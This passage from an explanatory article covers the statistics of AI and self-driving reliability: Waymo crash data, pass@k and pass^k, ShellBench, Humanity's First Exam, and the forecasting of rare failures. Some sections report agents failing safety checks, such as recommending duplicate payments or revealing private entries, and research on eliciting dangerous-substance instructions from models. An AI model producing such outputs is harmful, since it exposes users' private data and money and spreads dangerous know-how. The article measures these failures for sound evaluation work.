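This approach can save a lot of testing at 99 or 99.99 percent, but it doesn't solve the problem at one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini argued that almost all of the confidence at that level would have to come from the prior, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such a strong one. Evaluators should publish the prior and show how the result changes with a more pessimistic one. If a small change in the prior reverses the conclusion, the tests contributed little to it.

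### The example of self-driving cars

The same self-driving record can be large enough to support one claim and too small to support another. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to the US road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was lower.

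Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million required if there are no deaths. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed them. Waymo's safety comparisons include crashes regardless of who caused them. If this one counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

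The human death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's record. It counts deaths and includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison counts its vehicles involved in crashes and covers only surface streets. Waymo notes that in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would look much worse than it was.

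Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that this remained true after the latest update.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, compared with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas. These two figures imply the following approximate totals.

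| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely, but enough to show that it is much lower than a rate of 58 crashes over the same distance. The upper end of the exact 95 percent interval for three events is about 8.8, which is still about 85 percent below 58.

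The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its website shows a 100 percent reduction in each. How much this means depends on how many such crashes an average driver would have had.

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
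| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | about 15% |

The result for Los Angeles is strong evidence, but a driver no safer than average could easily have had a clean record in Atlanta. In a June blog post about its earlier data, Waymo (2026) claimed statistical significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, supports the overall finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, its crash rate was 4 percent higher.

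The researchers first had to decide what counted as a crash. Self-driving companies reported even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers examined 736 crashes across several companies and estimated that a human driver would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. As with cheating in METR's evaluation, the definition of failure can matter more than the sample size.

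People also disagree about whether an average driver is the right comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They attribute Waymo's advantage mainly to automatic emergency braking.

Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this objection. Its vehicles had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than recent models driven by people, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. But the study doesn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it is very hard to estimate how many miles impaired drivers cover, which makes it hard to calculate a crash rate for everyone else.

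Waymo's mileage therefore supports the claim that its vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on surface streets in the areas it serves. It does not yet show that they cause fewer deaths, or that they would do as well in snow, which is rare in the cities compared. Their injury crash rate was 96 percent below the human rate at intersections, but only 48 percent below it for front-to-rear crashes.

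### When the system or its use changes

These calculations all assume that every trial tests the same system on the same mix of tasks. When a developer updates a model, the earlier results describe a system no longer in use. They are still relevant if the new version is similar, but an update can add failures the old version never had.

Waymo's totals combine several versions of its software and hardware, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each one. The totals can therefore show how safe past versions were on average, but not that the newest is as safe. For new releases, Waymo relies on a separate safety case, which is a structured argument, based on test results and other evidence, that the system is safe enough.

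Frequent updates can make a strict target impossible to confirm. The office that gives its AI system 200 tasks a day would need 150 days without a failure to establish 99.99 percent reliability. If the developer replaces the model every 60 days, the office can collect only 12,000 results for each version. Even with no failures, 12,000 results rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 4,000.

The office could give some weight to the old results. If it treats each one as half a new result, 30,000 successes with the previous version count as 15,000, and the new version needs about 15,000 more. But the weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, so the office needs evidence for it.

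Running both versions on the same tasks is one way to get that evidence. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes some of the variation they share because they tend to do badly on the same questions. Suppose the two versions get different results on five tasks, and the new version fails all five. If they were equally reliable, this would happen only once in 32 such comparisons.

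Two versions of a system are harder to compare when failures are rare. If an update doubles the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a test of 30,000 tasks will produce about six failures instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. An evaluator may therefore miss the change before release, which is one reason to give an update to a small share of users first.

A change in use can raise the failure rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 100,000 typed requests but on 1 in 50 scanned letters, and a company tests it only on typed requests before letting customers send letters. Once letters make up 1 percent of the work, the overall failure rate will rise to about 1 in 4,800. Even a test with a million typed requests would not have revealed the problem.

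Waymo had a similar problem when it began driving on freeways. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service in November 2026 after vehicles repeatedly entered restricted areas, including a construction zone. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing Waymo's recall filing, reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes that autumn. None caused a collision, so Waymo's injury-crash figures would not have included them even if those figures had covered freeways.

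## Telling persistent failures from chance failures

A test with enough trials shows how often a system fails, but not whether it would fail the same tasks again. A failure is persistent if the system fails that task in all or nearly all runs. It is a chance failure if the system usually passes the task. Both kinds lower a pass rate, but retrying fixes most chance failures and almost no persistent ones.

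### Two systems at 99 percent

Suppose an erratic system has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it attempts any task, while a consistent system always fails the same 1 percent of tasks and always passes the rest. Both have a pass rate of 99 percent.

If someone picks a task at random and repeats it 100 times, the erratic system has a 37 percent chance of passing every time (its pass^100), the same as an agent's chance of completing 100 independent steps. The consistent system's pass^100 is 99 percent, because it passes all 100 runs unless the task is one it always fails.

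The difference disappears when the 100 tasks are all different. Either system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each new task, so both complete the whole series 37 percent of the time.

A firm that needs the same report every day would therefore do better with the consistent system, once it has checked that the report isn't one of the tasks the system always fails. A help desk that gets a different request from every customer would see about the same number of failures with either system. But a customer who gets a wrong answer from the erratic system can ask again, with a 99 percent chance of success, while asking the consistent system again never helps.

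Running each task twice, rather than once, makes it possible to tell these systems apart. The expected results for 10,000 tasks are as follows.

| System | Passed twice | Passed once | Failed twice | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 9,801 | 198 | 1 | 99.99% | 98.01% |
| Consistent | 9,900 | 0 | 100 | 99% | 99% |

### The beta-binomial model

Most systems have some tasks they nearly always pass, some they nearly always fail, and others in between. The beta-binomial model describes such a mixture. It gives each task its own chance of success $p$ and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Repeated runs of one task are independent, each with that task's chance of success. Averaging over all tasks gives

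$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

The pass rate is $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The other useful quantity is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

which is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. A single result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$. Part of this comes from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs of the same task, the same two parts as in Miller's formula for repeated runs. If $\rho$ is close to 0, the system behaves like the erratic one. If it is close to 1, the system behaves like the consistent one.

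An evaluator can also use $\rho$ to predict whether a system that failed a task once will fail it again on a rerun. The chance that it will is $(1-\mu)+\rho\mu$. The table shows how much this chance varies among systems that all have a pass rate of 99 percent.

| Share of variance between tasks ($\rho$) | Chance of failing again after one failure | pass@2 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.99% | 37% |
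| 0.1 | 11% | 99.89% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B had a pass rate of 51.7 percent and a pass^20 of 10.9 percent. A beta-binomial model fitted to those two figures predicts that the AI would pass about 91 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, close to the actual 89.4 percent.

In the same fit, $\rho$ is about 0.45 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.76 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 failed less often overall, but its failures were more likely to repeat. After failing a task once, it would fail the next run of that task about 84 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Qwen.

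### Three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. Each agent worked in a folder of emails, receipts, calendar entries and other files, some of them out of date. The researchers ran the models in five harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files and take actions, but left out one model in one harness. Each remaining pair of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs. On 90 of the tasks, a judge model checked the work against a list of criteria, and a run passed only if it met all of them.

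GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 62.5 percent. It passed 75.1 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8 percent all three times. If every run had the same independent chance of success, these figures would be about 95 and 24 percent.

The three published figures are enough to work out how much of the variance lies between tasks. Writing pass@3 as the average of $1-(1-p)^3$ and expanding it gives the average squared chance of success:

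$$\overline{p^2} = \text{pass@}1 - \frac{\text{pass@}3 - \text{pass}^{\wedge}3}{3} = 0.625 - \frac{0.751-0.488}{3} \approx 0.537$$

Subtracting the square of the pass rate, 0.391, leaves a variance between tasks of 0.147. The total variance is $0.625 \times 0.375$, or 0.234, so differences between tasks account for about 63 percent of it. This calculation doesn't depend on the beta-binomial model.

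Astra therefore had about a 77 percent chance of failing a task again after failing it once, compared with about a 14 percent chance of failing it after passing it once.

The 63 percent is variance between combinations of task, harness and effort level, not between tasks alone, because Astra's three figures are averages over five harnesses and three effort levels, all from the same runs. Astra's pass rate ranged from 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, to 65.3 percent in one called Pi. These differences in average score explain less than 1 percent of the variance between combinations, but the harness could explain more if Astra failed certain tasks mainly in certain harnesses.

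A company would use one harness, so it should look at the results for that harness. Astra passed 54.7 percent of the tasks on all three attempts in Codex (OpenAI's harness, not the 2021 model) but 37.7 percent in Claude Code.

The judge also adds variation. When it repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six got both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, acknowledges that the judge may account for some of the difference between attempts. Random grading errors make results look more like chance failures, so without them the share of variance between combinations would probably be higher than 63 percent. Errors that the judge makes every time look like persistent failures.

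An overall score can stay almost the same between attempts even when many individual results change, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Across three attempts in the Hermes harness, Astra averaged a 64.7 percent pass rate with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but it passed only 51.3 percent of the tasks all three times.

Three attempts per task also provide little information about longer series. A beta-binomial curve with Astra's pass rate and a $\rho$ of 0.63 gives a pass@3 of about 75 percent and a pass^3 of about 49 percent, close to the real figures. But so does a simpler pattern in which Astra always passes 42 percent of tasks, always fails 22 percent, and has a 56 percent chance of passing each attempt at the other 36 percent.

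| Pattern | pass^3 | pass^10 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 49% | 37% | 22% |
| Three fixed groups of tasks | 49% | 43% | 42% |

In the beta-binomial pattern, many tasks that Astra passes three times in a row still have a small failure rate, which shows up over 100 runs. In the other pattern, most of those tasks never fail. An evaluator who needs to know pass^100 has to run some tasks far more than three times.

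### Correct work that fails a safety check

ShellBench has separate criteria for correctness and safety. In one task, an agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic.

Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9 percent) failed a safety criterion. The share was 6.5 percent for Astra and 20.7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Grading only correctness would have raised the average pass rate across all models from 44 percent to about 49 percent.

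These failures were concentrated, with ten safety criteria accounting for 39 percent of all failed safety checks. In a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another, 422 of 531 failed a criterion that required a plan for picking up a child from school.

The school criterion partly measures completeness, because an answer that leaves out the pickup also fails. Koc and colleagues found the same problem with six of the ten most-failed safety criteria among the tasks they plan to publish. The judge may also have been too strict. Human graders who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked, but with only 10 of the 17 safety failures. The 9.9 percent figure is therefore rough, and probably too high as a measure of harmful actions. Recommending a second payment of the same bill is still a serious mistake,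 and a company would want to know whether it happens every time or only occasionally.

### Humanity's First Exam

Models also fail much simpler tasks. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on November 24, 2026, has 544 elementary prompts across 20 basic skills. Kelly and colleagues grouped them into 136 families of four to test whether a model succeeds on close variants as well as on repeated runs. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order.

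Faisal (2026), in the press account *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family of prompts has one seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The main score, family pass^4, requires correct answers to all four prompts on all four attempts, 16 in total. DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. By the counting formula for pass^k, one wrong answer in six runs lowers a prompt's pass^4 to one third, and two lower it to one fifteenth.

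The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this score, with individual results from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The worst of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

#### How the seeds affect the scores

The researchers began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, drew up a list of 23 separate skills from them, and wrote new prompts for each skill. In May and June 2026, they ran each prompt four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it as a seed only if at least one model failed at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. In all, 321 seed prompts met these requirements.

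Because of this selection, the scores don't measure how often models fail ordinary simple questions. A prompt that all five models always passed could not become a seed, even if it was typical of everyday use. The failure rate on simple questions in general is probably much lower than on this test.

The filter also let in some chance failures. Each candidate prompt had 20 opportunities to produce an error. If every model failed a prompt 1 percent of the time, it would still have an 18 percent chance of getting through the filter. When it did, its failure rate would average 5.5 percent in the selection runs but 1 percent in new runs, even though no model had improved.

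Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models have made significant progress on the test over the past six months. Some of that progress may come from this effect if the comparison uses the models that failed the seeds. It would help show how large the effect is to rerun those five models on the finished test and compare their results on the seeds and the variants.

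According to Faisal, the final set was also limited to seeds that at least three of four human raters had answered correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. The best models scored higher on single attempts, at 96 to 98 percent, although their scores also include the variants.

The human figure also doesn't show that people would do better across repeats and variants. A person with that accuracy would get all 16 answers right for about 21 percent of families if their errors were independent, but for about 91 percent if they always missed the same few families and made no other mistakes.

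#### Wrong answers in clusters

The published scores suggest that many of the best model's failures are persistent, or close to it, although Kelly and colleagues present the gap between solving a family once and solving it every time as a problem of reliability. Faisal reports a single-attempt pass rate of 97.8 percent and a family pass^4 of 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model's errors were evenly spread and independent, it would get all 16 answers right for only about 70 percent of families.

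At a failure rate of 2.2 percent, a family of prompts averages 0.35 wrong answers in 16 attempts. Only 7.6 percent of families have any wrong answers, so those families average about 4.6 each. That is more than the four wrong answers a single prompt would produce if the model failed it on all four attempts.

The five best models also scored 100 percent on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one success anywhere in the family is enough, a model could score 100 percent while failing one of the four prompts every time.

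The differences between models are also uncertain. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole families, because prompts in the same family are related. With 136 families, a score near 92 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points.

#### Images and reasoning

Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas attributes 31 percent of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent to miscounting objects. Part of this concentration reflects the researchers' choice of prompts, since the test contains 316 with images and 228 with text only. But models still made at least about twice as many errors per image prompt as per text prompt.

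Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. One likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model redo a calculation or check that it followed a rule, which can correct a slip. If the model has misread the image, more reasoning may only repeat the mistake. If so, many of the visual failures would come from a missing skill, while many of the text failures would come from slips in using a skill the model already has.

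In ShellBench, too, the effect of more reasoning effort varied by model. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate by 19.1 points and Astra's by 4.2, but lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1. So a company can't assume that a higher setting will fix the failures it cares about.

### When the same mistake comes back

A model that repeatedly fails a task may make a different mistake each time or the same one every time. In one ShellBench task, a user asks the model to choose a restaurant for that evening and name the exact files that settled the budget and timing. Across all models, the choice of restaurant was right in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the model didn't name the required files.

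GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw, another harness. If the harness made no difference, eight or more of the nine failures would occur in Codex only about 0.2 percent of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose this task as an example and a set of 100 tasks will contain some large differences by luck. Still, Sol can clearly name its sources, and something about working in Codex probably made it leave them out.

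An evaluator who tested Sol only in Codex might have concluded that it lacked the skill. If the evaluator had used only OpenClaw, the one failure would have looked like chance.

Some failures occur only when a model runs in certain harnesses. Gemini 4 Carbon appears to have left no files in 13.7 percent of its runs in Pi and 13.1 percent in Claude Code, but in none in OpenClaw. The researchers counted a run as leaving no files if it failed every criterion. For Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, the share was 18.9 percent in Claude Code and zero in Codex. These failures look more like compatibility problems than missing skills, and rewriting the task would probably not fix them.

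When most models make the same mistake, the task itself needs checking. The restaurant request asks for the files, so it is reasonable to fail an answer without them. But that answer could still help a user who mainly wants dinner, though not one who needs records for an expense claim. Removing the criteria about sources and outdated information would raise Astra's pass rate from 62.5 to 74.7 percent. The number of persistent failures therefore depends partly on what the evaluator requires.

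### Finding the cause of a failure

An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a failure by rerunning the task, rewording it, simplifying it, supplying a fact or tool that may be missing, and checking the task and its answer key. Suppose a model gets the neon-sign question wrong, where the correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue".

#### Run it again

The evaluator starts by running the same prompt ten more times with the same settings. If the model passes all ten, the original failure was probably due to chance. A model with a failure rate of 26 percent or more on this prompt would pass all ten less than 5 percent of the time. If the model fails all ten, its success rate on the prompt is probably below 26 percent. Both calculations leave out the original failure, because the evaluator chose the prompt for that failure.

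Comparing the wrong answers also helps. If the model always gets the same four colors right and gives the same wrong color for the fourth word, it is probably misreading that word. If its answers differ each time, it may be guessing.

#### Change the wording

Next, the evaluator rewrites the question without changing the problem, for example by asking for "the color of letter number three in every word". Each new version also needs several runs, or the evaluator can mistake a chance success for a sign that the new wording fixed the failure. If a model passes a prompt only 10 percent of the time and the evaluator tries ten equally hard wordings once each, the model has a 65 percent chance of passing at least one.

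Suppose a model fails eight times in ten with the original wording and once in ten with the new one. If the wording made no difference, at least eight of the nine failures would fall on the original wording less than 0.3 percent of the time. That is good evidence that the model has the skill but is sensitive to wording. If the model instead fails three times in ten with the original wording and never in ten with the new one, the evidence is much weaker, because all three failures would fall on the original wording by chance about 11 percent of the time.

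Variants can also reveal a weakness that at first looks like a chance slip. Vendrow and colleagues used a set of similar problems to link Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake on the school bus problem to prime numbers. Rerunning the bus problem alone could not have revealed that link.

#### Make it simpler

The neon-sign question requires a model to read the words, find the third letter of each, recognize five colors and list them in order. The evaluator can test these steps separately by asking what the sign says, what the third letter of each word is, and what color a single letter is.

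If the model fails one of these simpler questions every time, the evaluator has found a more specific weakness. If it passes all of them but often fails the full question, small error rates may be adding up. A model that identifies each color correctly 98 percent of the time will get all five right only about 90 percent of the time.

For the same reason, Kelly and colleagues designed each seed prompt to test one skill. In an earlier set of 500 prompts, one prompt often combined several skills, so a failure could have had several causes.

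#### Supply what may be missing

The evaluator can also give the model a typed list of the words with the color of every letter. If the model answers correctly, it can follow the instructions but can't read the sign well enough. If it still fails, the problem is at least partly in finding the letters or listing the colors.

An agent working with files might fail because it missed a fact. In the ShellBench dinner task, a saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has hired it for that evening. If an agent recommends that restaurant, the evaluator can point the agent to the email and run the task again. If the agent then chooses correctly, it probably missed the email the first time or didn't realize that it mattered.

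A tool can make the same kind of difference. Humanity's First Exam doesn't let models run code, so a model that miscounts letters there might count them correctly in a product where it can write and run a short program. The model still can't count letters reliably on its own, but a company that always provides the tool may not need it to.

#### Inspect the task

A wrong answer key or an unclear question can look like a persistent failure. One prompt in Humanity's First Exam asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" have no steam rising from them. People could disagree about which mugs are in the forefront, so an evaluator might mark the intended area and run the question again. If several models then switch to the expected answer, the original wording was probably at fault.

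It is often worth inspecting failures early, because grading errors are common. In ShellBench, human graders confirmed only 64 of the 80 failed criteria they checked. An evaluator who started with reruns could use many of them to investigate a weakness that the system doesn't have.

#### Reading the pattern

Taken together, these checks usually point to one of a few causes.

| Same prompt, run again | Other checks | Most likely cause |
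|---|---|---|
| Passes nearly every time | Passes reworded versions too | Chance slip |
| Fails nearly every time | Passes most reworded versions | Skill sensitive to wording |
| Fails nearly every time | Fails reworded and simpler versions, may pass with the right tool | Missing skill |
| Fails nearly every time | Passes once the evaluator supplies a fact | Missing information, or failure to find it |
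| Fails nearly every time | Several models agree on another answer, and careful readers reject the key | Faulty task |
| Passes about half the time | Passes reworded versions about half the time | Skill that the system has but applies unreliably |

A failure can have more than one cause. A model may read images poorly and also be sensitive to wording, and a faulty answer key can hide either problem. To separate the causes, the evaluator should change one thing at a time and return to the original prompt between changes.

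Reruns for diagnosis should not change the published score. If an evaluator reran only the tasks that Astra failed in ShellBench and counted any new successes, Astra's score would rise from 62.5 to about 71 percent. This higher score is Astra's pass@2, and it doesn't show which tasks Astra passed the first time but would fail on another attempt. To find those tasks, the evaluator also has to rerun a random sample of the passes.

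When reliability is high, rerunning the failed tasks takes only a small part of the testing budget. A system that is 99 percent reliable fails about 100 of 10,000 tasks, and running each of those ten more times adds 1,000 runs. The results will show roughly what share of the failures is persistent. A system that is 99.99 percent reliable fails about one task in the same test, which is too few to show whether its failures usually repeat.

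## Looking for rare failures outside the test set

When a system fails one task in 10,000, an evaluator needs about a million random tasks to collect 100 failures. At 10 cents a run, that costs $100,000 for each version of the system. Tail failures are failures so rare that an ordinary test set shows few or none of them, but a large deployment can still produce many. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment that handles ten billion will receive about 100.

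This example assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test. That stops being true when customers start sending something new, like the scanned letters described earlier.

### How the mix of tasks sets the failure rate

A failure rate is an average over types of task. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the tasks and the system fails it at rate $q_i$, the overall failure rate is

$$q = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + \cdots$$

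A benchmark's designers choose the shares when they choose the tasks, and the company's customers choose them again in use.

Suppose that the system fails on every handwritten form and on 1 in 10,000 other inputs. Handwritten forms make up 0.1 percent of the test, so its pass rate there is 99.89 percent. The company then offers the service to customers who often write by hand, and handwritten forms rise to 5 percent of the inputs in real use.

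| Share of handwritten forms | Failure rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% (the test) | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 98.99% |
| 5% (real use) | 5.01% | 94.99% |

The same system now fails about 46 times as often as it did in the test. A random test of 1,000 inputs would have had a 37 percent chance of containing no handwritten forms. A test of 10,000 would have contained about ten, but those ten failures are easy to overlook in a score of 99.89 percent unless someone sorts the failures by type.

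The company can fix this by testing each type separately, with a few hundred handwritten forms instead of one or two, and then calculating the overall failure rate for the mix it expects. The more common a type could become, the more thoroughly the company has to test it. If it knows only that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 handwritten forms, those forms add at most 1 failure in 100,000 tasks when they make up 0.1 percent of use. At 5 percent of use, they could add up to 1 in 2,000, which is the most the company in the earlier example can allow from all types combined.

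This works only for types of input that somebody has thought of. For the rest, an evaluator can try to use the available inputs to estimate how badly the system would do on the worst inputs in a much larger set.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Most tests record one answer per query and mark it as acceptable or not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Researchers can estimate $p$ by sampling many answers and counting, or, if the behavior is one particular sentence, calculate it directly from the model. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 even if every answer seen so far was harmless.

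They then convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which keeps the order of the queries but makes the highest values easier to extrapolate. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many measurements, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls in nearly a straight line at high scores:

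$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with $n$ queries, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast, and undoing the conversion turns it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Looking at queries that are ten times rarer divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase in rarity divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

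| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have missed the behavior. But the forecast is that among a million queries, the worst one will produce it about once in 15 attempts.

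Even when no single query is likely to cause a failure, small probabilities across many queries can add up, just as small failure rates per step do over a long task. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Anthropic models, with queries that tried to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. In a separate result, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

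A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because a forecast of 1 in 2,000 then covers anything from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. Most of the tests also used the probability of one specific output as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast may fail even then, because a small sample can miss the kind of input that causes the worst failures. If that kind makes up one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other queries. The forecast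 can also fail because the true tail bends away from the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose to fix this by training the model itself so that its riskiest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. But the training needs a collection of inputs large enough to include the rare kinds, so it probably offers little protection against a kind that nobody collected.

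### Making rare failures common

Evaluators can also make failures more frequent during the test and correct for this afterward. The technique is called importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in real use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ test inputs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}F(x_i)$$

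so a failure counts for less if the test made its input more common.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 mixes two languages, and an evaluator builds a test of 1,000 requests, half of them mixed. Mixed requests are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so the evaluator counts each failure on a mixed request as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the system fails 100 of the 500 mixed requests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 50,000. With random sampling, the evaluator would need about 50,000 requests to find one such failure.

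The correction also gives some failures more weight. Ordinary requests are only half as common in this test as in real use, so each failure on one counts double. A single such failure would raise the estimate from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500. The method is therefore precise only if the evaluator has correctly guessed which kinds of requests fail.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, replaced the guess with an automatic search. They estimated how often a small language model, given random text of a certain kind, would output one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of text, such as fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities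 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. The first treats each position in the text separately and samples tokens more often if they raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the second worked better on the larger ones. They think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

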